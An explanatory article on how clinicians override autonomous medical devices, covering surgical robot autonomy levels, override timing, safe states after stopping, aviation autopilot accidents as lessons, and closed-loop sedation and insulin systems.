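# Clinician override of autonomous medical systems: who holds control, how overrides are designed, and what is recorded

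## What an override is and what it has to achieve

A clinician override is an action that stops, replaces or rejects what an automated medical system is doing or recommending. Overrides are needed for devices that do not wait for a command before each action. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists such devices, including insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery, implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms, and surgical robots with some autonomous functions. A clinician still supervises the treatment and must be able to intervene when the device makes an error.

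Suppose a robot is dissecting tissue beside an artery. The surgeon approved its plan a minute ago and is watching the screen. The instrument tip starts to move towards the artery along a path she would not have taken, and she wants to stop it. Whether it stops in time depends on how soon she sees the movement, how long she hesitates, where the stop control is and how quickly the arm responds. Even if it stops in time, the instrument is still inside the patient, and cutting current may still be running through it.

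### Rejecting, stopping and being blocked

A surgeon can override a robot before it moves, by rejecting its plan, or while it is moving, by stopping it. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a separate mechanism for each. The robot cuts tumours out of hydrogel models of kidneys. It displays each cutting plan and keeps the cutting arm still until a human supervisor approves. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the software takes a new image and plans again. To halt a cut already under way, the supervisor terminates the program that drives the arms. That command acts below the planning software, so the arm can stop without waiting for the planner to reach a convenient point.

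Rejecting a recommendation is mostly a matter of judgement, because the device does not act until the clinician responds. When a device is already acting, the clinician has to stop it or take over quickly.

Sometimes the clinician does the moving and the device limits what she can do. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the Mako, a robotic arm for orthopaedic surgery. The surgeon moves the milling tool by hand, and the arm constrains her movement when the tool reaches a virtual boundary around the bone that the plan marks for removal. If she has good reason to cut further, an override means getting past that boundary. Designers distinguish a soft limit, which a person can pass by deliberate action, from a hard limit, which nobody can pass during use. An infusion pump has a soft limit if it delivers an unusually high dose once a nurse confirms it, and a hard limit if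 it has no way to accept that dose.

### Authority, mode and level of autonomy

Control authority is the power to determine what the device does, including whose command it follows when human and machine disagree. Designers assign this authority in advance, and they do not always give the highest level to a person. In *RoboAssist* (2026), a design for a humanoid robot that assists in surgery, a software monitor has the highest authority. Once the monitor triggers an emergency stop, it overrides every movement command until an explicit external recovery signal arrives. Having a stop button is therefore different from having final authority, and a device can give a person either one without the other.

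The effect of a command also depends on the system's mode, the state that determines what a given input does. On a surgeon's console with a clutch pedal, the instrument follows the surgeon's hand while the clutch is engaged, but stays put when she releases it to move her hand to a more comfortable position. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports that over 46 such releases during an operation on a pig, the right hand moved by a median of 56.5 mm and the instrument by a median of 0.10 mm. A surgeon who has lost track of the mode could therefore make the right corrective movement without correcting the instrument's position.

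A device's level of autonomy is how much of the task it performs by itself. The usual scale for medical robots comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which borrowed the idea from self-driving cars and set out six levels from 0 to 5. The table pairs these levels with surgical examples from Yip and Das and from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Lee, Baker and colleagues found no cleared robot above Level 3. The last column follows from the definitions of the levels.

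| Level | What the robot does | Example | How the surgeon stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | da Vinci, which the surgeon operates from a console | Holds the controls still |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or constrains while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Mako arm at its virtual boundary | Stops moving the tool |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task that the surgeon starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | Gives a separate stop command |
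| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy for the surgeon to select or approve | TSolution One, which plans the operation and mills bone while the surgeon watches | Rejects the plan, or gives a separate stop command |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | No cleared robot | |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | None exists | |

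For overriding, the important change is between Levels 1 and 2, which Yang and colleagues describe as a move from continuous to discrete control. Up to Level 1, the surgeon's own hand supplies the motion, so the instrument stops when she stops moving. From Level 2 upwards, the instrument keeps moving unless she intervenes.

Authors apply the scale differently. Lee and colleagues start theirs at 1, so a robot entirely under the surgeon's control counts as Level 1. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, although the surgeon validates the plan beforehand, which fits the original wording of Level 3 better. That article seems to grade by whether the machine alters tissue without a human hand on the tool, whereas Yang and colleagues grade mainly by who makes the decisions. Anyone comparing two "Level 4" systems should check which criterion the author used.

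An autonomy level also omits whether the robot can change its plan during the operation, which a supervisor badly needs to know. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) separates automatic behaviour, where the robot executes a predetermined sequence, from autonomous behaviour, where it changes its plan in response to unexpected events. A surgeon can check a predetermined sequence against the plan she approved, and any departure is a fault. If the robot replans as it goes, a departure might be a fault or a sensible adaptation, and she has to work out which while the instrument is moving.

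### The time an override has

A surgeon overriding a system near an artery has to notice the wrong movement, decide to intervene and act. The system then has to yield, and the patient has to be left safe. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

Noticing when an override is needed is hard for a clinician who isn't operating the robot. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that if a human chooses when to intervene, she must monitor the robot continuously and correctly predict what it will do next. Alternatively, the robot can request help when its own estimate of uncertainty is high, but this only works if that estimate rises before the error occurs.

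Deciding takes time too, and experience does not necessarily shorten it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot navigating mapped spaces. Novices relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot being stuck near a wall, while people familiar with the robot gave it more time to recover. The study did not involve surgery, and the type of scenario affected timing more than expertise did. Still, a delay that is harmless when a robot is stuck at a wall could use up the whole margin for intervening when a surgical robot is near an artery.

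The time a person takes to act depends on practical details such as where the button is. *ARTS* (2026) presents a three-arm research platform for minimally invasive surgery, in which one button at the supervisor's station stops all three arms. Terminating a program from a computer, as Kilmer and colleagues' supervisor does, presumably takes longer than pressing a button. The machine usually adds little delay by comparison. On the console in the pig study, all 101 presses and releases of the pedal took effect within 0.2 s. In the kidney system, the controlled stop begins within 0.002 s on one arm and 0.008 s on the other, though a moving arm then needs a little longer to come to rest.

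Put together, these times give a condition that any override of a moving device has to meet:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{yield}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Time is measured from when the device begins to go wrong. For a tool heading straight at a vessel, the time until harm, $t_{\text{harm}}$, is the distance to the vessel divided by the tool's speed.

In an example with invented numbers, a tool is 4 mm from a vessel and moving towards it at 5 mm/s, so it will arrive in 0.8 s. The surgeon needs 1.0 s to notice, decide and act, and the machine needs another 0.1 s to stop. The override therefore takes 1.1 s, which is 0.3 s too late. If the tool were moving at 2 mm/s, it would take 2.0 s to arrive, which would leave a margin of 0.9 s.

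In the first case, the surgeon would still have been 0.2 s late even if the machine had stopped instantly. A lower speed (anything under about 3.6 mm/s would do), a greater distance, or a surgeon who sees the problem sooner would help. A designer has direct control only over the speed and the distance.

The speeds in the example are realistic. Kilmer and colleagues cap their robot at 5 mm/s when it moves near tissue without touching it, and at 2 mm/s when it moves or cuts inside tissue. They calculate that the lower cap gives the supervisor about 3 s to intervene while the tool crosses the 6 mm of healthy tissue that the plan leaves around the tumour. That figure assumes the cut follows the plan. In their eight test operations, the margin was too wide or too narrow by an average of 1.61 mm. If the cut ran that much closer to the tumour than planned, the supervisor would have about 2.2 s.

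Even 3 s is not enough if the supervisor cannot see the error. According to the same paper, a cut that strays into a tumour often goes undetected until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. No stop control can satisfy the inequality when noticing takes that long. The paper therefore treats approval of the plan, before the arm moves, as the main protection against a wrong cut. This is sensible, but safety then depends on the supervisor's ability to spot a bad plan on a screen.

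Another response is to rely less on the human. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analysed how a robot assisting at breast imaging could cause harm, and found that several of the unsafe actions occur at transitions, when the system treats a person as steady or ready and she is not. The proposed constraints include blocking motion until the required confirmations are complete, and automatically pausing or slowing the robot when the patient moves unexpectedly. An automatic pause removes the delay of human reaction, but only for hazards that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect.

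Regulators are aware of the timing problem. In a presentation on 4 August 2026, Agler, a deputy office director at the FDA, listed errors that a machine executes before the user can interrupt or override it as the first of several risks. The others were patient harm, users rejecting sound automation, failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions, automation bias (accepting an output without checking it enough) and loss of situational awareness. Automation bias and loss of situational awareness add to the first risk, because a clinician who trusts the device too much, or has lost track of what it is doing, will be slower to notice an error and decide what to do. The mitigations Agler suggested are all forms of testing, from bench work to clinical studies. Human factors testing, which observes people using the device, is the natural way to measure the terms on the left of the inequality.

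### When stopping is not safe

An override that stops a tool a millimetre short of an artery has acted in time, but the patient may still be in danger, because in medicine the treatment is frequently what keeps the patient stable. Industrial machines, by contrast, are often safe once they have stopped.

Infusions are the clearest case. Norepinephrine, which supports blood pressure in patients with shock, has such a short half-life that it must be infused continuously, and even a planned syringe change can disturb the patient's blood pressure. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) followed 411 exchanges in 50 patients. Blood pressure fell by 20% or more within 15 minutes after 12.4% of the exchanges that nurses made by hand, and after 5.5% of those that linked pumps made automatically. The researchers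 stopped randomising after 36 patients, so the difference between the methods is somewhat uncertain. The falls after manual exchanges happened even though trained nurses had a full syringe ready, whereas a clinician who simply halts a faulty pump has no replacement running.

Taking over can itself put the patient at risk. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* found unstable blood pressure after about 15% of pump changeovers, even with an automated and standardised method. The only independent risk factor was a change in the drug's concentration. A clinician who replaces the machine's infusion with one of a slightly different concentration may therefore destabilise the patient's blood pressure even if delivery is never interrupted.

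Similar problems arise in surgery. In a partial nephrectomy, which removes a tumour and spares the rest of the kidney, the team clamps the blood supply before cutting and restores it after repairing the organ. If the robot halts in between, the kidney stays without blood until somebody finishes the procedure or releases the clamp, so the surgeon still has limited time to act.

An override also has to account for an instrument that is already in the tissue. On the *ARTS* platform, the stop button leaves the motors powered so that the arms hold their position instead of sagging, and motion resumes only after a separate reset. Holding still is probably the best default, but the patient's breathing still moves the tissue against a rigid tool. In the pig study, a fault on the patient's side of the system froze both instrument tips for 3.7 minutes. Freezing the arms also does not necessarily cut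 the current. *ARTS* gives the electrosurgical unit, which supplies the cutting energy, its own power switch. In the kidney system, an assistant has to pull out the cutting tool's power cable. An electrode that stops moving while live keeps heating the same spot, so making the kidney robot safe in the middle of a cut takes two separate actions, and possibly two people.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what each device should do when automatic control ends. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, states that the delay in a human takeover must have a known upper bound, and that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. A norepinephrine pump might wait safely by continuing at the last acceptable rate, while an electrosurgical arm would hold its position with the energy off.

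According to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, FDA guidance on devices that adjust therapy from continuous patient measurements defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Clinician overrides often happen when the device has detected no fault, so the state that follows a human stop needs its own design.

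## Aircraft automation that worked against its pilots

Pilots have been taking control back from automatic systems for much longer than surgeons have, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct the failures second by second. One of the most instructive is the crash of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The crew pushed against the autopilot for about half a minute. By the time it disengaged, it had put the aircraft so far out of balance that the pilots lost control.

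### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

The first officer was flying the final approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever. This control on the throttles starts a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, adds power and climbs away. The table shows what happened from that moment. The times come from the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Nagoya A300 Accident Report* (1996). Some of the heights come from *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later review by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

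| Seconds | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 ft | The first officer triggers the go lever. Thrust rises and the aircraft levels off, above its approach path. |
| 13 | 1,040 ft | Both autopilots come on in go-around mode while the first officer is trying to get back down to the path. |
| 31 | about 880 ft | The autopilot has tilted the stabiliser, the large surface of the tail, from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit. |
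| 43 | about 700 ft | The autopilots go off. The stabiliser stays at 12.3°. |
| 57 | 510 ft | The captain takes over and pushes the control column nearly as far forward as it will go. |
| 66 | | The captain calls "Go lever" and the crew adds thrust. The aircraft climbs steeply and loses speed. |
| 86 | 1,730 ft | The aircraft has stalled, and its nose drops. |
| 100 | Ground | The aircraft crashes beside the runway. |

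The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Pushing the column made things worse because the autopilot countered it with a larger control surface. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. The stabiliser in front of it has about three times the area and moves more slowly. It balances, or trims, the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the column forward or back, and on the A300 the autopilot could adjust it. In go-around mode the autopilot was set to climb. The first officer's pushing held the aircraft below that climb, so the autopilot kept tilting the stabiliser further nose-up.

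At first the two roughly cancelled out, which hid the problem. The aircraft drifted back towards its normal approach path, as the captain had asked. The main clue was that the column had become very heavy. The first officer tried to relieve the load with the trim switch on his control wheel, but that switch did nothing while the autopilot was on. He could have disconnected the automatic trim by turning the trim wheel on the centre console by hand.

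The pilots had little chance of seeing the stabiliser move because, according to the FAA, the trim indicators were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The aircraft also had an audible warning of stabiliser movement, but it was silent by design when the autopilot was in command.

As the aircraft slowed, its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) increased. Too large an angle causes a stall, in which the wing loses lift, so the A300 automatically added thrust to prevent one. This made the problem worse, because the engines hang below the wings and extra thrust pushes the nose up. When the captain decided to go around, normally the safe way out of a bad approach, he added still more thrust.

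The captain had recognised the mode. He pointed out straight away that the first officer had triggered the go lever, and warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But he apparently didn't know what that mode was doing to the tail. A surgeon could be in the same position if her screen correctly displayed "automatic" but didn't show how the robot was responding to her corrections.

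### The modification that China Airlines postponed

In most modes, a pilot could disconnect the A300's autopilot by applying more than 15 kg of force to the control column. In land and go-around modes, no amount of force on the column would disconnect it. The pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but not of the stabiliser.

Airbus knew about this hazard. Its operating manual described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but warned that the autopilot would trim against a pilot who used it. The design relied on crews not pushing against the autopilot for long, but they had already done so in at least three incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and had recovered each time.

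In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kg of force above 400 ft. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and the French authority did not make it compulsory. China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, and Flight 140 took off without it more than ten months after the offer. The first officer began pushing against the autopilot at over 1,000 ft, so the modified software would probably have disconnected it if he pushed hard enough. The benefit would have depended on how soon he passed 15 kg, because the stabiliser reached its extreme position within 18 seconds.

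The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the captain had trained from an outdated check sheet, which lacked an exercise on autopilot misuse during a go-around. People involved told the investigators that the simulator he used did not reproduce the override behaviour in go-around mode, though the commission could not determine whether this mattered. The first officer's instructor had marked the exercise as done, but nobody could establish what the training had involved.

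Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including the pilots' poor coordination and the captain's late takeover, but also the design of the go lever, the lack of a direct warning, the unclear manual and the failure to make the modification mandatory. It also concluded that routine training can only partly prepare a crew for such an emergency, and asked for a design review that took account of how people think under stress. The FAA's review is a little unfair in describing the investigation as focusing primarily on crew error.

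Taiwan's regulator ordered the modification a week after the crash, and China Airlines had completed it only about four months later. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) went further and asked for an autopilot that disconnects under a specified force at any altitude and in any mode, and an alert whenever the stabiliser is moving.

### What the US rule requires

The FAA later rewrote its general requirements for autopilots in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which applies to new airliner designs and significant changes to existing ones. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies force to the flight controls to override it.

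This requirement specifies a result and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance on acceptable but not compulsory ways to comply, defines an override as an attempt to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. Pressing the off button is therefore not an override in this narrower sense. Under the guidance, the autopilot can disengage when a pilot applies significant force, or it can stay engaged if neither sustained force nor its sudden release creates a hazard.

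If the force needed to disconnect the autopilot is too low, a pilot who bumps the column while leaving the seat will disconnect it, but if the force is too high, a pilot may struggle against the autopilot without ever disconnecting it. According to the guidance, 25 lb (about 11 kg) has worked on some aircraft outside the approach phase, and higher forces are acceptable for some approaches, landings and go-arounds.

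A threshold alone would leave part of the Nagoya problem unsolved. If an autopilot disconnects at 15 kg and a pilot pushes steadily with 12 kg, the autopilot stays on and could trim against him for half a minute. Under the guidance, the automatic trim also should not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages.

The regulation also requires each pilot to have a control on the control wheel that quickly disengages the autopilot. The cockpit must indicate the current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning distinct from all others. In normal conditions, disengaging the autopilot must not cause more than a minor disturbance to the flight path.

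The guidance also recommends "bark before bite", meaning that an autopilot near the limit of its control should alert the pilot before it disengages. An autopilot can get near that limit while working normally, for example when holding an aircraft that is badly out of trim. If it then disengages, the pilot suddenly has to supply that control. An infusion controller that has been running at its maximum rate for ten minutes is in a similar state. It has detected no fault, but a clinician who intervenes takes over a patient whose condition the controller was barely managing.

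### Automation surprise

The researchers Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Typical causes are modes that are hard to see, weak feedback about what the system is doing, and mode changes that nobody commanded.

The 1991 incident near Moscow involved all of these. An Airbus A310 was climbing in go-around mode while its pilot pushed the column forward to lower the nose. As at Nagoya, the autopilot trimmed the nose up and did not disconnect. When the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for capturing that altitude. In this mode, the same push on the column disconnected it. The nose rose to about 88° and the aircraft stalled. It climbed and fell four times before the crew recovered, and during this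 time they believed the autopilot was still on.

A pilot can also hold an automatic system back for a while without realising how much depends on his grip. In September 1993 an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti when its automation started a go-around at a programmed point. According to the FAA, the pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued the landing. One lever slipped and moved to full forward thrust. With one engine pushing forwards and others in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

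A better mode display would have helped in these cases, but perhaps not enough. The FAA's guidance says that crews can miss a displayed mode change, especially under high workload, and suggests a separate alert where missing it would be dangerous. It also calls for displays that let pilots work out how their own actions will interact with the system. At Nagoya, the words "go-around" identified the mode, but a warning that the autopilot was trimming against the crew would have been more useful.

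### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation worked against pilots who were flying by hand. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

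A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released them. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots stopped MCAS this way more than twenty times, but it kept starting again.

Boeing had also removed an override that 737 pilots might have expected to work. On earlier models, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, so a pilot's instinctive reaction to a dropping nose also stopped its cause. MCAS bypassed this cutout because Boeing had designed the system for steep manoeuvres in which the pilot would already be pulling back, and the cutout would have kept it from working. Without the cutout, pilots lost their most natural way to stop MCAS when the sensor was wrong.

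Pilots could still cut electrical power to the trim motor with two switches. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew did this on the same aircraft and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was out of trim and flying fast. They could not turn the trim wheel by hand, probably because of the air pressure on the tail. As at Nagoya, stopping the automatic system did not reverse the trim it had already applied.

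Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the unwanted trim and respond within about four seconds. In a 2019 review, the US accident investigators criticised the evidence for such assumptions. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out which of several problems mattered most, which takes longer than reacting to a single fault in a test. A manufacturer that measures how fast a surgeon stops a robot should reproduce the alarms and other distractions that the fault would cause.

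The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column. This last change probably matters most for overriding, because the pilot can still control the aircraft without diagnosing the fault or finding the right switch in time.

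### Hard and soft limits in the air

The MAX pilots were trying to overrule a single function. Airbus and Boeing also disagree about how far a pilot should be able to overrule an aircraft's general safety limits, such as the limit on bank angle. In normal operation, the computers on a modern Airbus impose a hard limit of 67°, which a pilot cannot exceed however far he moves his sidestick. The Boeing 777 has a soft limit of about 35°, beyond which the control wheel resists but a pilot who pushes harder can keep banking.

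The argument for a hard limit is that pilots in an emergency have no time to work out how close the aircraft is to its limits. An Airbus pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest safe climb. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too gently or too hard. The argument for a soft limit is that no designer foresees every emergency. Exceeding the limit may sometimes be the least bad choice, or the computer may apply the limit wrongly.

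An Iberia Airbus A320 met strong gusts just before landing at Bilbao in February 2001 and began to sink quickly. Both pilots pulled back to raise the nose, but the gusts had activated the computers' protection against a high angle of attack, which kept the nose down. The aircraft hit the runway so hard that the nose gear collapsed. All 143 people on board survived, and Airbus later changed the protection software.

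The Bilbao accident shows that a hard limit can block a manoeuvre that pilots need. We cannot tell from it which philosophy is safer overall, because investigators write reports on crashes that a limit contributed to, while a flight on which a limit stops a frightened pilot from stalling usually lands and few people hear about it.

Hard limits are also harder to justify in medicine because the right limit depends on the patient. A manufacturer can measure an aircraft type's stall angle in test flights and apply it to every aircraft of that type, but a dose that is dangerous for one patient may be necessary for another. A boundary set around bone may also be in the wrong place if the patient has moved since the scan. A hard limit makes sense if crossing it would be wrong for almost any patient, or if the device can reliably measure the individual patient's limit. Otherwise, a soft limit seems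 the better default.

### Air France 447 and sudden handback

Losing hard limits during a flight can also be dangerous. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

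This time the pilots had full control authority, with nothing opposing them, and the aircraft could still fly. But they received control without warning at high altitude, where an aircraft is sensitive to handle and crews rarely fly by hand. They also had unreliable speed readings and a set of alarms to interpret.

The stall warning then misled them. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the sensor data and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning returned. Anyone relying on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

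"Bark before bite" would have helped little here, since the speed readings failed within seconds. A better fallback might have kept the wings level and the nose at a moderate angle while the crew worked out what had happened. The pilots could have done roughly the same by barely touching the controls. This is an argument for giving medical devices a fallback mode that stabilises the patient for a while before the clinician has to act, wherever the device can still do that safely. It is also an argument against handing over control and removing a protection at the same moment without making both changes obvious.

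### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Pilots have defences that a surgical team may lack. Altitude usually gives them time to respond. They also have written procedures for many failures, a second pilot with a full set of controls, and a type rating, a qualification for the specific aircraft they fly.

The two Airbus stalls show that height gives a crew time to recover. The aircraft near Moscow first stalled at about 4,300 ft, and its crew had room for four recovery attempts. The aircraft at Nagoya stalled at about 1,730 ft and crashed 14 seconds later. The kidney robot's supervisor had even less time, about 3 seconds. A drug infusion often leaves more time than that, so aviation procedures that depend on diagnosing a problem before acting suit drug delivery better than cutting.

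Medicine has some form of the other defences. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, point out that surgical checklists, safety time-outs and simulation training for teamwork all have roots in aviation. But a checklist for starting an operation does not cover how to take over from a robot halfway through a cut. A second surgeon may be present without a second set of controls, and surgeons who use the same robot may have trained to different standards.

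Medicine will need to do more than copy these defences. Both pilots at Nagoya held the right type rating and had more than 1,000 hours on the A300-600R. The captain noticed the wrong mode at once but did not take over until 44 seconds after the autopilots came on. Meanwhile, the first officer was pushing partly because the captain had told him to descend. Air France 447 had ample height and more than one qualified pilot. Crews with all this support can still lose track of what the automation is doing, so a surgical team with less support will need more help from the design of the device.

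Patients also differ from aircraft in ways that affect an override. Ong and colleagues mention that patients vary biologically and, unlike passengers, make decisions about their own care. They add that aviation has well-funded central bodies to oversee safety, whereas the equivalents in healthcare may be fragmented. Variability is the biggest difficulty for a designer, because nobody can predict how a particular patient in shock will respond when a clinician takes over a drug infusion as precisely as engineers can calculate how an A300 will respond to a given stabiliser angle.

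The problem of two controllers working against each other does transfer to medical devices. Suppose a device adjusts norepinephrine to keep a patient's mean blood pressure at 75 mmHg. The patient starts bleeding, and the anaesthetist wants a lower pressure, say 60 mmHg, until the surgeon has closed the vessel. In a hurry, she leaves the device's target unchanged and gives a drug that lowers blood pressure. The device detects the fall and increases the norepinephrine. She gives another dose, and the device increases the infusion again.

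She then realises what is happening and switches to manual. If the pump continues at its last rate, the patient will still be receiving far more norepinephrine than before. When the other drug wears off, the blood pressure could rise sharply while the vessel is still open. The high rate is left over from the conflict, just as the stabiliser was left at 12.3°. So although holding the last rate is a reasonable fallback after many faults, it is a poor one after a conflict.

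The US autopilot rule suggests a better design. The device should detect a sustained conflict with the clinician, stop increasing the infusion and alert her that it is working against her. When it hands back control, it should display both the current rate and the rate before the conflict began. An aircraft can detect opposition from the force on the control column, but a pump has no such signal unless someone records the other drugs as they are given. The designer may therefore have to infer the conflict from an unusual rise in the infusion rate.

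### Flight rules for clinical AI

Ong and colleagues, a group of clinicians and airline safety specialists, concentrate on the people who use the technology. They argue that doctors should treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a "digital copilot" and remain the pilot in command themselves, although they note that developers and hospitals share responsibility for safety. Their article is a reasoned opinion and does not test its recommendations. It makes five:

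- Hospitals should measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and consider requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice. They could also track how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of overreliance.
- Trainees should learn basic reasoning and practical skills before they get routine access to AI.
- Medical education should define the minimum that a clinician must know about AI, including its typical failures and biases.
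- Teams should rehearse scenarios in which the AI fails, so that clinicians learn when to trust, question or override it. Each session should end with a structured debriefing.
- Clinicians should understand how a system behaves in practice well enough to know when to engage and disengage it. They do not need to understand the inner workings of a neural network.

European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some surgeons also rehearse rare complications, but Ong and colleagues observe that this is often ad hoc. Simulation seems the most useful of the five proposals for overriding an autonomous device, provided the simulator reproduces the override accurately. The Thai simulator in the Nagoya case did not, which shows that a crew can complete the approved training without encountering the behaviour that matters.

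The article also suggests unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine. This is reasonable for software that helps a doctor read images, since she can still read them without it. It would be risky with a device that is delivering treatment, so those breaks should be done in a simulator.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an editorial by Vaishya and Vaish (2026), makes a similar proposal for trainees. In its "AI-off" assessments, a trainee forms her own diagnosis and plan before comparing them with the AI's recommendation. This should help her reject a bad surgical plan before a robot starts moving. It helps less with errors during the movement, when she has no time to develop an alternative plan.

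Ong and colleagues describe a simple procedure for pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing. They reduce the level of automation step by step, or disengage it completely, and fly manually until the situation is clear again. The paper sees a parallel in automated anaesthesia, where the clinician should know the system's limits and switch to manual control if the patient drifts outside the expected range. Reducing automation step by step is only possible if the device has intermediate levels. A pilot can turn off the autopilot's navigation while it continues to hold the aircraft level, but a robot that can only run or stop has no such setting.

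Aviation also limits when a crew may use automation. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system, for example, when the crosswind exceeds the system's maximum. Ong and colleagues doubt whether generative AI, which produces text or other content and can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, can yet work within such clearly defined limits. The manufacturer of a device with a narrower task could specify limits in advance, such as the range of blood pressures in which a controller may operate or the amount of tissue movement at which a robot must not start cutting.

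## Closed-loop sedation and insulin delivery

Physiologic closed-loop control devices measure the patient continuously and adjust a drug dose from the readings. They differ in what a person can override. Sedasys, a sedation system that left the US market in 2016, could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only a clinician could increase it. The iLet, an insulin system now in use, calculates every dose, and the user cannot add or change one. Patients usually operate insulin systems themselves, so they often perform overrides without a clinician present.

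### How a closed loop works

A closed-loop device has three components, according to FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). A sensor measures something about the patient, a control algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a pump delivers the treatment. In an insulin system, the sensor sits under the skin and estimates glucose. The insulin lowers the patient's glucose, which changes the next reading. The iLet, one such system, adjusts its delivery every five minutes.

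The algorithm uses only what the sensor measures, while a clinician can consider the whole patient. Those measurements can also be wrong, as when a system that controls anaesthesia from brain waves picks up interference from the surgeon's electric cutting tool. A clinician who can see the cause of a bad reading has a good reason to override the system.

Drugs also delay the effect of an override. A pump can stop almost at once, but the drug already in the body keeps working. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies, reports that the iLet's algorithm assumes insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after a dose. When someone stops an insulin pump because glucose is falling too fast, the override therefore does not take full effect until the insulin already delivered wears off. The delay can also lead users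 to take too much insulin. Someone who sees no effect 20 minutes after an extra dose may take another, and the two then act together, which diabetes specialists call stacking.

### What Sedasys could do by itself

Propofol is a fast, short-acting anaesthetic that can stop a patient's breathing. Its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, built Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could use the drug. The system was designed for mild to moderate sedation during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in adults with no more than mild disease.

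FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys and the clinician divided control. The clinician entered an infusion rate. Sedasys calculated a starting dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and checked responsiveness by playing a sound and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze.

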